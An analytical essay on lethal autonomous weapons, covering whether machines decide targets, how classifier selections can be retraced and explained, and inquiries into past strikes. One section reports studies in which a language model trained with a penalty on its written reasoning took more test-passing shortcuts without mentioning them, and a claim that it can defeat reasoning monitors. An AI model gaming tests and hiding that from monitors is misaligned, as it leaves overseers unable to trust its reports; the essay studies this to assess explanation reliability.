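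Some of these steps produce information about the warehouse, and others commit somebody to a course of action. Sari calls the first kind identification and the second "selection" in a narrow sense. The law of war uses the narrow sense when several military targets would bring a similar advantage and the attacker must select the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. An air force that could cut a railway at either of two bridges must know that both are lawful targets before it chooses the one outside the city. For autonomous weapons, Sari prefers a broad sense of "selection" that includes both identifying and choosing, because a machine that searches for its own targets does some of each.

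A weapon could in theory take over all of this work, part of it or none. Sari considers a weapon that does all of it unrealistic for now, since it would need computing power and intelligence feeds close to those of a headquarters, and even headquarters have automated only separate tasks. A missile fired at a radar that people have already found and approved is at the other extreme. Its seeker improves its aim, but the missile does not pick the target or compare it with others. If the crew lets the seeker accept any radar of a certain type within a search area, Sari adds, the missile begins to select. On this account, mines do not select targets, because they typically apply no criteria, make no comparison and merely react to whatever sets them off.

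Autonomous weapons fall between the extremes. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automatic, even in an autonomous weapon, because people still choose the category of target. To show how people and machine divide the work, Sari breaks the attacker's legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked.

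The Harpy's operators complete the legal classification before launch, when they determine that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then does at least part of the remaining work, which is to detect a signal, check that the match is close enough, and establish that this particular transmitter belongs to the category. Sari regards the weapon's share as modest because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the category.

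The machine does more in Sari's other example, which is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. Normally the crew assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would classify what it saw, rank the candidates, divide its attack among them, and track each one until impact. It would also rely on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so a plywood decoy or an oddly shaped lorry might be mistaken for a target. The maker says users must decide whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target, so the same model could be used to strike either a target that people chose or one that it found itself.

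Sari's account explains well why a pre-aimed missile differs from a Harpy. It is less convincing on mines, where it depends heavily on the word "typically". A tripwire makes no comparison, but the CAPTOR compared the sounds around it with those of a submarine. Sari answers that a mine waits for something to set it off while a Harpy actively searches. This difference matters to anyone who hoped to stay safe by staying away. But a Harpy that dives on the first matching radar has compared that radar's signal with its library, not with another target. If this counts as selection, the CAPTOR selected too, but if selection requires weighing one possible target against another, many Harpy attacks involve none.

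### The case that only people decide

The ICRC says that users do not choose the specific target, but also that a human always decides to attack. It reconciles these claims by treating the attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon. That person must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. To support dating the attack from activation, the ICRC cites a treaty on mines that applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine.

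Sari disagrees about how much a person can settle at that point. The duty to verify applies to the actual radar, which nobody can verify before the weapon finds it. Nor can anyone weigh the expected civilian harm without knowing what is beside the target. Operators might launch a Harpy that, an hour later, detects a radar next to a clinic missing from their maps. On the ICRC's account, they should have foreseen such a case or confined the weapon to an area where it could not arise. On Sari's, some of the judgement still had to be made after the launch. On both accounts, the operators chose to launch the weapon without choosing that particular radar as its target.

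In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues more radically that machines do not decide. The law defines attacks as acts of violence, and only an agent can act. A weapon is not an agent, so it cannot attack anybody and can only "execute processes" on a soldier's behalf. An artillery shell follows the path set by its initial firing position, and a guided missile follows its programming. Either may drift in ways nobody foresaw, but neither decides where to land. Wood extends this argument to weapons that use machine learning, including those whose output varies at random.

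Wood tests the argument with the example of an enemy headquarters in a city. A commander can destroy the building with a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. Or the commander can send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress reliably and weapons less reliably. It would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, so either attack would be proportionate.

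The drone aims at a cleaner whom the bomb would only have caught in the blast, and in that respect it may still seem worse. Wood replies that the commander is the only attacker and directs either weapon at the headquarters, a lawful target, so the cleaner's death is incidental in both cases. Because the drone would kill fewer civilians, the commander would break the law by choosing the bomb.

If Wood is right, there is no second attacker inside the drone to accuse. But that doesn't explain why the drone shot the cleaner and spared the secretary at the next desk. The bomb falls in the same place whatever either of them is holding, whereas the drone fires because of the mop. "Executing a process" describes the shell, the vending machine and the drone equally well, so it leaves out the feature that people find disturbing, which is that the outcome depends on how the machine classifies each person.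 Wood can trace the drone's behaviour to the commander because the commander can predict it, but the commander can predict only that three to five people will die, not which people.

The philosopher Michael Robillard attributes the decisions to the people behind the machine. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Robillard, 2017) says there are no killer robots, "just us". *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* describes these weapons as the mechanical form of much larger institutional intentions. Designers make plans, other people accept jobs and write software, and still others put that software to military use. The essay asks whether critics would also want to ban a way of organizing an army that raised the same problems.

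In an imaginary office, ten thousand clerks each do one small sum from an instruction card and pass the answer on. Together they carry out the calculation that a classifier performs, and the office labels a photograph "tank", though no clerk has looked at it. If the army then shells whatever was in the photograph, the people who set up the office and acted on its labels have plainly made decisions. They would still have made those decisions if a chip had replaced the clerks.

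But the office also shows a gap in Robillard's argument, because people can decide everything about a procedure without deciding its result. The organisers of a lottery set all its rules, but neither they nor the drum of numbered balls decides who wins. Showing that a drone did not decide to hit a particular tractor therefore does not show that a person did, since perhaps nobody did. A minefield is a lottery in the same sense, so this possibility does not distinguish the drone from a minefield.

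### How much agency a decision requires

Wood's conclusion depends on how much one requires of an agent. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hold that an agent must be able to make genuine choices and take responsibility for them. They compare this to how courts distinguish people of normal capacity from young children and the temporarily insane. By that standard, only far-future science-fiction machines would be agents. A definition that required agency would cover no existing weapon, so Lundgren and Wood define autonomous weapons by what the weapons can do without further human input.

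Lundgren and Wood note that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes landmines and even dogs trained for combat. They exclude dogs by limiting their own definition to machines, but dogs also pose a problem for their standard of agency. A dog that chases one intruder and ignores another is doing something that a falling shell is not, although no court would hold the dog responsible. If a dog can decide without being responsible, deciding requires less than Lundgren and Wood claim, and a machine might one day meet the requirement.

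*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) places autonomous weapons between two extremes. At one end is the anti-personnel mine, which "decides" when to explode only in the sense that its pressure sensor sets it off. At the other are human beings and imagined machines with free will. The weapons of interest are too complex to understand as merely elaborate landmines but still fall well short of a human mind. Sparrow therefore counts a weapon as autonomous only if some uncertainty remains, even when it is working perfectly, about what it will attack and why. This criterion is meant to exclude the Phalanx gun. Sparrow's model case is a weapon whose behaviour depends heavily on machine learning.

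Sparrow expects that people will have to speak as if such a weapon had reasons in order to account for what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a computer adopts it by thinking "it wants my queen", because working through the program's calculations would be hopeless. How useful the stance is depends partly on what the observer knows. An engineer with a complete and readable explanation of a drone's behaviour would not need to talk about what it wanted. If people say that the drone decides because they cannot otherwise account for what it does, then the first premise of the case for a new category depends on the second, that people cannot retrace the machine's selections, and the two premises no longer support the conclusion independently.

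Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Sparrow also argues that who decides matters morally, because even in war people must treat their enemies as persons and not merely as obstacles. A soldier who fires at an enemy relates in some way to that enemy as a person. When an autonomous weapon attacks, there is a sense in which "no one" decides whether the target should live or die.

But Sparrow recognises that this treats the robot as the killer. One could equally regard it as a tool with which an officer kills somebody whose identity is not yet settled. The relation would then hold between the officer and the victim, as it must with a mine if it can hold there at all. But Sparrow suggests that a machine with some agency, or a convincing imitation of it, might break the link between the officer's intention and the victim, which also bears on who should answer for the death. Sparrow grants that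 some of the weapons then being planned would probably have no agency. For those, the objection is instead to what their use expresses. Many people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and Sparrow thinks that widely shared feeling is enough to justify a ban. This version of the objection rests on social convention, so it does not require showing that machines decide.

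*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) defends the popular aversion to these weapons with two objections. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules that a machine could compute. The second is that even if a machine's choices matched those of the best soldiers, it would not make them for the right reasons. A soldier who joins a just war out of racial hatred might shoot only lawful targets and break no rule, but most people would still find something wrong with the killings. Like that soldier, a machine would kill without the right reasons, even though it feels no hatred.

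Wood therefore agrees with Purves and colleagues that machines do not act for moral reasons, but draws the opposite conclusion. For Wood, a weapon that cannot act needs no reasons, so the commander's reasons are the ones that count. For Purves and colleagues, a choice to kill lacks something if it rests on no moral reason. Their objection works only if the machine's output is enough like a choice to require a reason, and critics can ask why the same is not true of a mine's explosion. A supporter might reply that the drone replaces a soldier's judgement, while the mine replaces a fence. But armies also lay mines in place of sentries, who judge whom to shoot.

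Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that fault these weapons for not being human. One such objection holds that deciding to use lethal force requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and to risk sacrifice, which machines cannot do. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away may do little of either. Anyone who applied that standard consistently would also have to condemn much ordinary warfare.

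### The premise without the word "decide"

Supporters of the premise can avoid the dispute over agency by claiming only that no person decided which individual the weapon would strike. This can be true of a weapon whether or not machines are agents, so even Wood could accept it without changing position.

The restated premise distinguishes a Harpy from a missile fired at a radar that the crew picked out. It needs more care when the victims are people inside a building. Sparrow points out that an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there. But the officer has still decided which building the missile will hit, and a spy in the lobby could have identified the people inside. A mine is different because, when a soldier lays it, there may be no fact yet about who will step on it. Sparrow calls such a victim "actually indeterminate",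 rather than merely unknown.

So the restated premise covers the mine as well, and may even fit it better than it fits some autonomous weapons. Dumouchel observes that people who lay mines know nothing about what the eventual target will be, while those who launch a Harpy know at least that it will be an enemy radar. That overstates the contrast, because the sailors who laid a CAPTOR mine knew that its target would be a submarine. But someone who buries a simple pressure mine under a path knows less about the victim than almost any drone operator does. If leaving the individual target unsettled made a weapon new in kind, the pressure mine would be the clearest example.

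A supporter could add that the weapon must search for its victim, which would exclude the pressure mine. The addition is not arbitrary, because people can keep out of a fenced minefield, whereas a searching drone can reach someone who has stayed at home. But the Harpy, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s and the CAPTOR's torpedo also search for their targets, so the amended premise would cover decades-old weapons that contain no trained software.

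A better addition is that no person settled which individual target the weapon would strike, and no person wrote the rule that settled it. This excludes the Harpy and every mine and missile that works by a written rule. It includes the drone over Zaporizhzhia, if investigators are right about it, and would include Sauer's tank-recognising mine if the camera alone could set it off. The addition therefore distinguishes weapons that use written rules from those that use learned ones, and mines and missiles can be in either group.

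The amended premise is no longer about deciding, and it makes the argument depend on what people can find out about a learned rule. If engineers could read the rule out of the weights and state it as plainly as an entry in the Harpy's library, the only remaining difference would be that a training program, rather than a person, had produced it.

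## What it takes to retrace a machine's selection

Whether people can retrace a selection depends on how much they want to know about it. An investigator may want to know only what the weapon hit and when, or also why it hit a farmer's water tank rather than the lorry beside it. The second premise of the case for a new category, that people cannot retrace what trained software selects, doesn't distinguish between these tasks. Part of the retracing is easier with software than with a human soldier.

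### Four levels of retracing

A machine's selection can be retraced at four levels. The lowest is a record of what the weapon sensed, did and hit, and when. The second is replay, which means running the same machine on the same input to see whether it does the same thing again. The third is the cause, for which investigators must find which features of the input produced the result, so they can say what would have made the weapon pass by. The fourth is the justification, a reason for treating this object as a target that somebody could defend or dispute.

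Suppose a farmer's trailer sets off a pressure mine that explodes under any load above 150 kilograms. The crater and fragments are the record. Investigators can replay the event by pressing on an identical mine with its charge removed. The cause is that one wheel put 400 kilograms on the plate, and a wheelbarrow would have crossed safely. Only the soldier who laid the mine can give a justification, perhaps that it would keep enemy vehicles off the track. That may be a bad reason if farmers use the track every day, but anyone can understand it and argue with it.

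Suppose a munition like the Harpy destroys a harbour's traffic radar. Its library has an entry for an enemy air-defence radar, with frequencies from 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz and pulse intervals from 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds. Before impact, the munition transmitted its readings of the harbour radar's signal, which were 3.05 gigahertz and 1.1 milliseconds. Engineers can feed the same signal to another seeker on a bench and watch it match. They can name the cause exactly, because both readings fall inside the entry's ranges and a frequency of 3.2 gigahertz would have fallen outside. The selection also has a justification, since an analyst believed that such signals came from hostile air defences and an officer approved the entry. Investigators can ask why the analyst drew the range too widely.

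The third weapon is a drone flying over a farm. Its classifier scores a white cylinder of water at 0.91 as "fuel tank", above a threshold of 0.8, and the drone dives. If the drone transmitted the picture and the score, the record is better than the mine's. Engineers who have the picture and the weights can also replay the selection, and the software will return 0.91 each time. That confirms that the log is genuine and that the computer did not malfunction. But replaying the selection does not show whether the classifier responded to the cylinder's shape, its colour, or the tin roof beside it, which looks like the canopy of a petrol station.

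The justification is harder to find. People chose the label "fuel tank" and presumably had a military reason for attacking fuel, but they wrote no rule that investigators could criticise as they could the analyst's entry. Developers can offer a test record instead. If 97 of every 100 objects that scored above 0.9 in trials were fuel tanks, there is reason to trust a score of 0.91. But the record applies equally to the 97 correct answers and the 3 mistakes, so it cannot explain why the system mistook this cylinder for a fuel tank.

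| Level | Pressure mine | Radar-homing munition with a signal library | Drone with an image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Crater and fragments | Signal measurements, if the munition sent them | Picture, scores and software version, if the drone sent them or its memory survived |
| Replay | Press on an identical mine without its charge | Play the signal to an identical seeker | Run the saved picture through the saved weights |
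| Cause | A load above the threshold | Two measurements inside an approved entry | Uncertain until engineers experiment |
| Justification | The reason for mining that place | The reason for approving the entry | The reason for attacking that class, plus a test record |

To replay a selection exactly, engineers need the weights the drone carried that day, because developers may have retrained the software since, and the picture as the classifier received it, before any compression for transmission. Designers may also have built in some randomness so that an enemy cannot exploit a fixed pattern, a possibility that Kwik and Van Engers (2021) discuss in *Algorithmic fog of war*, their legal analysis of opaque weapons. In that case the log must include the random numbers. Kwik and Van Engers also note that a weapon that destroys itself on impact is especially difficult to evaluate later, but a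 Harpy destroys its measurements in the same way. Nobody can replay a soldier's decision, but engineers can record and replay a selection made by trained software, so in this respect the premise that the reasoning cannot be retraced is wrong about trained software as such.

### How a classifier reaches a score

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 of them, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer of a typical network takes a small patch, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is high enough. One set of weights might give a high total wherever a bright area meets a dark one, and so detect edges. The next layer does similar arithmetic on the first layer's totals, and so on through many layers until the last produces a raw total for each label.

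A standard formula then converts the raw totals *z* into scores that add up to one:

score for label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^*z* over all the labels)

Suppose the drone's labels are "fuel tank", "lorry" and "shed", and their raw totals are 5.0, 2.4 and 1.3. The resulting scores are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Scores must add up to one whatever is in the picture, so a classifier of this design with no label for water tanks has to divide the whole score among the labels it has. The 0.91 means that the cylinder matched "fuel tank" much better than "lorry" or "shed", not that there was a 91 per cent chance of finding fuel inside.

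Investigators could print out every weight for a complete description of the software, but this would not help them much in retracing a selection. Unlike a line in a radar library, which describes a particular radar, a single weight in a neural network represents nothing in particular, because it helps to score sheds and lorries as well as fuel tanks. Its value is whatever made the answers slightly better during training. Kwik and Van Engers point out that people cannot visualise a function of even 17 variables, and that a deep network may contain thousands of artificial neurons, none of which determines the output alone.

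The law professor Scott Sullivan, in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), distinguishes three sources of opacity. Armies keep their software secret, most people lack the training to follow it, and its operations do not correspond to steps in human thought. An army can remove the first two by giving a competent investigator access to the software. The third would remain, because the investigator could follow millions of multiplications one by one and still not find a reason for the machine's selection.

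In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw a related distinction between systems that people could understand with enough skill and time, and systems that nobody may be in a position to understand. They place virtually all software trained on large datasets in both groups. They add that developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. But one reason they give for why nobody may be able to understand a system is that the underlying mathematics may not be known yet, and further research could change that. Responsible Statecraft's phrase "by design unknowable" is stronger than this supports. Engineers can examine all the weights and run any experiment on them that they can think of.

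### Methods for finding the cause

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to build "glass box" systems that people could understand, according to *Managing Expectations*, from the Indian think tank ORF. Researchers have since developed several ways to look for the cause of a classifier's answer.

To make a heat map, software calculates how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the most influential areas red. If the red falls on the tin roof, an investigator may conclude that the classifier mistook the farm for a petrol station.

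An investigator can draw the wrong conclusion from a heat map even when it has been calculated correctly. Popular methods of this kind systematically credit parts of the input that have no connection with what the software is predicting, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Suppose the image is hazy, and a patch showing the cylinder has brightness *t* + *h*, where *t* comes from the tank and *h* from the haze, while a patch of sky has brightness *h* alone. A classifier can isolate the tank by subtracting the second from the first, since (*t* + *h*) − *h* = *t*. The two patches have equal weight in that calculation, with opposite signs, so the heat map colours the sky as strongly as the cylinder, even though the sky holds no information about whether a tank is there. An investigator might decide that the drone had mistaken a cloud for a fuel tank, when the classifier was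 using the sky to subtract the haze.

To check whether a heat map is right, researchers need a case where they already know the answer. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* described one such test in 2022. Researchers could also create a case by training a classifier on pictures in which only a small mark in one corner predicts the label, then checking whether the map highlights the mark. A method that does well there may still fail elsewhere. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) examined research on images, text and networks of linked data, and concluded that the methods could not be relied on to work for every task. An investigator would therefore need evidence that a method works on this particular drone's classifier.

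Engineers can take a more direct approach by altering the picture and scoring it again. Suppose the score falls from 0.91 to 0.35 when they cover the tin roof with a grey rectangle, but only to 0.88 when they paint the cylinder green. With the threshold at 0.8, the drone would apparently have flown on if the roof had not been there. This finding is similar to the one about the harbour radar's frequency, except that engineers had to discover it by trial instead of looking it up.

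These tests can also mislead. The grey rectangle may be unlike anything in the training pictures, so the score may change because of the rectangle, not the missing roof. If either the roof or a nearby lorry is enough for a high score, covering one at a time leaves the score high, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Covering every combination of regions solves this second problem, but it is practical only when there are few regions. Twenty regions give about a million combinations, which a computer scoring 100 pictures a second can finish in three hours. Fifty regions would take it more than 350,000 years.

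Engineers also cannot test for something that has not occurred to them. Classifiers trained to find disease in chest X-rays have relied on the tubes that doctors had already inserted in sick patients. Engineers can test for this by removing the tubes from the images and checking whether the score changes, but until they suspect the tubes, they may spend a long time studying the lungs instead.

A third approach examines the network's internal values. Engineers look for a group of values that rises whenever a picture contains, say, a canopy, then suppress that group and see whether the score for "fuel tank" falls. This can reveal a dependence that examining any single patch of the picture would miss. However, the engineers chose the name "canopy" based on the pictures they happened to examine, and the same values might also rise for awnings or parked aircraft.

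With enough experiments, engineers may be able to establish what would have changed a classifier's output, and they can repeat those experiments on the software that made the selection. They may therefore be able to find the cause, though with less certainty and at more expense than with a radar library. An investigator who relied on one heat map might get it wrong.

### From a cause to a reason

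Even a perfect account of what caused a machine's selection might not justify it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a similar gap in science. Researchers check that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check establishes that the model works the way the world does. Oh and Jin accept that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided other evidence supports them.

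The farm example shows this gap. Suppose the classifier was right 97 times in 100 and the experiments correctly show that it relies on tin roofs. Tin roofs may still have nothing to do with storing fuel. Most fuel tanks may have stood under roofs in the area where developers collected their pictures. Finding the cause would then show that there had been no good reason to strike this cylinder. The gap is much smaller with the Harpy because, as Sari notes, the signal defines the category of target.

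Developers could avoid some of this by building readable software from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models rather than with black boxes that are explained afterward. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) still cites her article. A readable target profile might give points for a cylinder of a certain size, for pipes and for nearby tankers, and require a minimum total. But the software would first have to find the pipes in the picture, probably with another trained classifier. Such a system would still be easier to examine, since an investigator could see that the software had reported pipes where there were none.

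Many developers expect readable software to perform worse. Sullivan treats this as a belief that may or may not hold in a given case, while Kwik and Van Engers accept that armies will have to give up some performance. The readable drone's mistakes would be easier to explain, but it might also hit more water tanks than the opaque one.

### Weapons that could write down their reasons

Some AI systems now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A drone that did this might log "white cylinder, canopy, parked tankers, so a fuel depot", and an investigator could read the justification. Researchers have studied whether such text can be trusted, but in language models rather than weapons.

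In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's October account of its safety work on a language model, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run that went wrong. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, such as getting a program to pass its tests without doing its job. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. By the end, someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts.

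Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone who judged the behaviour by the wording would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text seems to have caused the drop in mentions. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

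The second run is encouraging because it suggests that written reasoning can stay informative if developers don't train the model to change it. Armies might find that hard. If reviewing officers reject a drone's reports and developers retrain it until its reports pass, the training rewards reports that officers accept, whether or not they match what produced the selection. Newer models may also be able to adjust what they write. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

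When a system records a written reason for its selection, engineers could test that reason against the image. If the stated reason is a canopy, for example, they can cover the canopy in the image and see whether the selection changes. If the selection stays the same, the canopy was probably not the reason, even if it sounded sensible. This test does not work on a drone that carries only an image classifier, because the classifier produces only scores.

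### Predicting a weapon without explaining it

An army might not need explanations before an attack if it could predict well enough what its weapons would hit. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. UNIDIR's press release, *Mystery Machines*, says people had argued about the "black box dilemma" without being clear what "predictability" or "understandability" meant. The word "transparency" is no clearer, because *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a survey of how states use the term, found that it can cover predictability, understandability and reliability.

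A landmine is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Testers can estimate how often a classifier will make a mistake even if they don't understand how it works. Suppose they show it 3,000 randomly chosen farm buildings and it mistakes none of them for a fuel tank. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand.

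Kwik and Van Engers argue that people need different information before and after a strike. A commander about to launch has no time to trace an algorithm but needs a reasonable idea of how the weapon will behave in that place and against the enemy's likely countermeasures. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, similarly thinks that operators need not be programmers but must know what falls inside the target profile, including things they do not intend to hit. After a mistaken strike, investigators need to know the cause to prevent another. Finding it is urgent with software because hundreds of other drones may be flying with the same fault. The cause may also involve the enemy, for instance if a soldier's attempt to hide from the classifier leads it to mistake a civilian for a target. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the separate question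 of whether the law can treat an attack as discriminating when nobody can explain its outcome.

The testers' figure of one in a thousand holds only for buildings like those in the test. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reject the assumption that testing ensures predictability, partly because the world changes after training, as when an army adopts new uniforms. This problem applies even to a classifier with fixed weights. Some of the paper's other warnings, such as that a machine may resist being switched off, have little to do with software that only labels pictures. Unexpected events can change the behaviour of even highly predictable systems, according to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. They also affect older weapons, for example when a radar-homing missile meets an unlisted harbour radar.

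Still, people who know the cause of a weapon's behaviour can often predict where it will go wrong, which is much of the value of having an explanation before launch. If engineers learn before deployment that the classifier relies on tin roofs, they can warn commanders not to use it near farms. Otherwise, they have to guess which differences between the test range and the battlefield will matter. Kwik and Van Engers therefore want developers to do most of this work during design and testing, and to pass what they learn to commanders as instructions and restrictions.

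### Using what nobody fully understands

People use many things well without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use opaque weapons well in the same way. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who can tell from small cues what the animal is about to do. An operator can likewise learn where a system performs well and how it behaves near its limits. People can also recognise what matters in a situation without being able to state a rule for it. For example, a person might hesitate to attack an enemy soldier who is bathing, while a targeting system might correctly identify the soldier but fail to register the bathing.

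Wood and Rebera attach strict conditions to the argument. By default, commanders should not deploy an opaque system. They should consider it only when they would otherwise exhaust their capacity for judgement, and even then they should first look for simpler machines or subordinates to do the work. Wood and Rebera picture this capacity as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system and finishes the day well above zero has delegated too much. No one should deploy such a system without a minimum understanding of what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be.

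The comparison with an animal handler fits some weapons better than others. A handler works with the same dog for years and sees what it does. A crew that supervises a ship's defensive gun gains similar experience. But the operators of a one-way attack drone launch each one once and may never learn what it hit. The next batch may also carry retrained software that behaves differently, and familiarity with one version could make the operators overconfident about the next.

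Commanders would also have to judge how tired they are while already tired. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that research increasingly suggests extensive use of AI weakens people's ability to monitor their own thinking. If so, relying on these systems may weaken the skill that Wood and Rebera count on to keep that reliance in check. Holland Michel suggests interfaces that require the user to check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. That could help when a person approves each attack or launch, but not when the drone finds its target an hour later and out of contact.

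The requirement for a minimum understanding is harder to meet than it appears. In an example from Wood and Rebera, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the weapon's users may not know which mistakes the software can make, and so cannot choose limits that would prevent them. They can still restrict the weapon to an hour of flight or an empty stretch of sea without knowing anything about the software. But such limits work by keeping the weapon away from things it might mistake for targets, so a commander who wants to use it among farms and petrol stations cannot rely on them.

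Good judgement before the launch also leaves the strike on the water tank unexplained. Doctors could show that aspirin irritated the stomach, long before they knew the mechanism, by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. Investigators could do something similar with the drone by running hundreds of farm pictures, with and without tin roofs, through its classifier. They can do this only if the army has kept the classifier's weights, and they can be sure which cylinder set off the attack only if the drone sent back its picture. The argument from practical judgement is therefore much stronger for an army that keeps both the weights and the picture than for one that keeps neither.

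## What investigators have reconstructed after real strikes

The third premise of the case for a new category is that people can always trace what a landmine or guided missile does to a human choice or a simple trigger. Many people also assume that a soldier's decision is easier to retrace than a machine's. Inquiries into real strikes test both assumptions. But governments mostly investigate strikes that have gone badly wrong, so the sample is skewed, and the armed forces under investigation often hold the evidence.

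### A minefield, a missile and an air-defence battery

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel and cut loose 22 moored mines of a German type, with so little rust and marine growth that they must have been laid recently. In its 1949 judgment, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid the mines there without Albania's knowledge. But the court never established who had laid them, so the explosions could be traced to the mines' triggers but not to the person who chose the location. The premise that a mine strike can be retraced therefore holds here only if tracing it to a simple trigger is enough, without tracing it to a human choice.

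A harder case comes from the Falklands War, when guided missiles hit a ship that nobody had chosen as a target. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine naval jets fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at echoes on their radar, from too far away to see the ships. British warships launched chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that reflect radar and give a missile's seeker a false target. The Exocets missed the warships and struck the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores, which had no chaff. Twelve men died, and the ship later sank under tow.

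The Royal Navy's board of inquiry had a good record of the attack from survivors and crews on nearby ships, but it could not examine the missiles because both were destroyed. The accepted explanation is that chaff drew them away from a frigate and that their seekers then locked on to the next large echo. This is an inference from how such seekers work, since nobody recovered what either seeker detected in its last seconds. The pilots could have explained why they attacked the group of ships, but not why the missiles hit this one. So even with a guided missile, people can trace the strike only to a human choice to attack something nearby and to a rule that engineers can state.

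On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The battery, its software and its crew survived, so investigators could examine the rule and question the people who had relied on it. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat justified. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Patriot crews had also learned in training to react quickly and trust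 the system. If this crew had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Investigators in this inquiry retraced the misclassification almost completely, identifying the criteria that the aircraft had met and explaining why they were bad. If the classifier had been learned, investigators could have run the radar tracks of other returning aircraft through the software and counted how many it mistook for missiles, but they would have had no written criteria to criticise. Readable criteria did not make the weapon safe in the meantime. On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado's loss and long before the summary appeared, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

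### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia attack on 24 August 2026, seven weeks after the drone exploded. It relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this attack and others on the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet's summary, lists their findings. The drones carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Besides the list of target classes, the computer contained images of the terrain for navigation.

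The experts inferred from these findings that no person had chosen the drone's final target. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian retelling of the investigation, acknowledges that a missing antenna would not prove this on its own. A drone can follow a preset route without contact with its operator. Antena 3 adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but the drones were also comparing the ground below with stored images, which could explain the chip without any target recognition. The list of target classes is much better evidence, because a drone does not need one to navigate.

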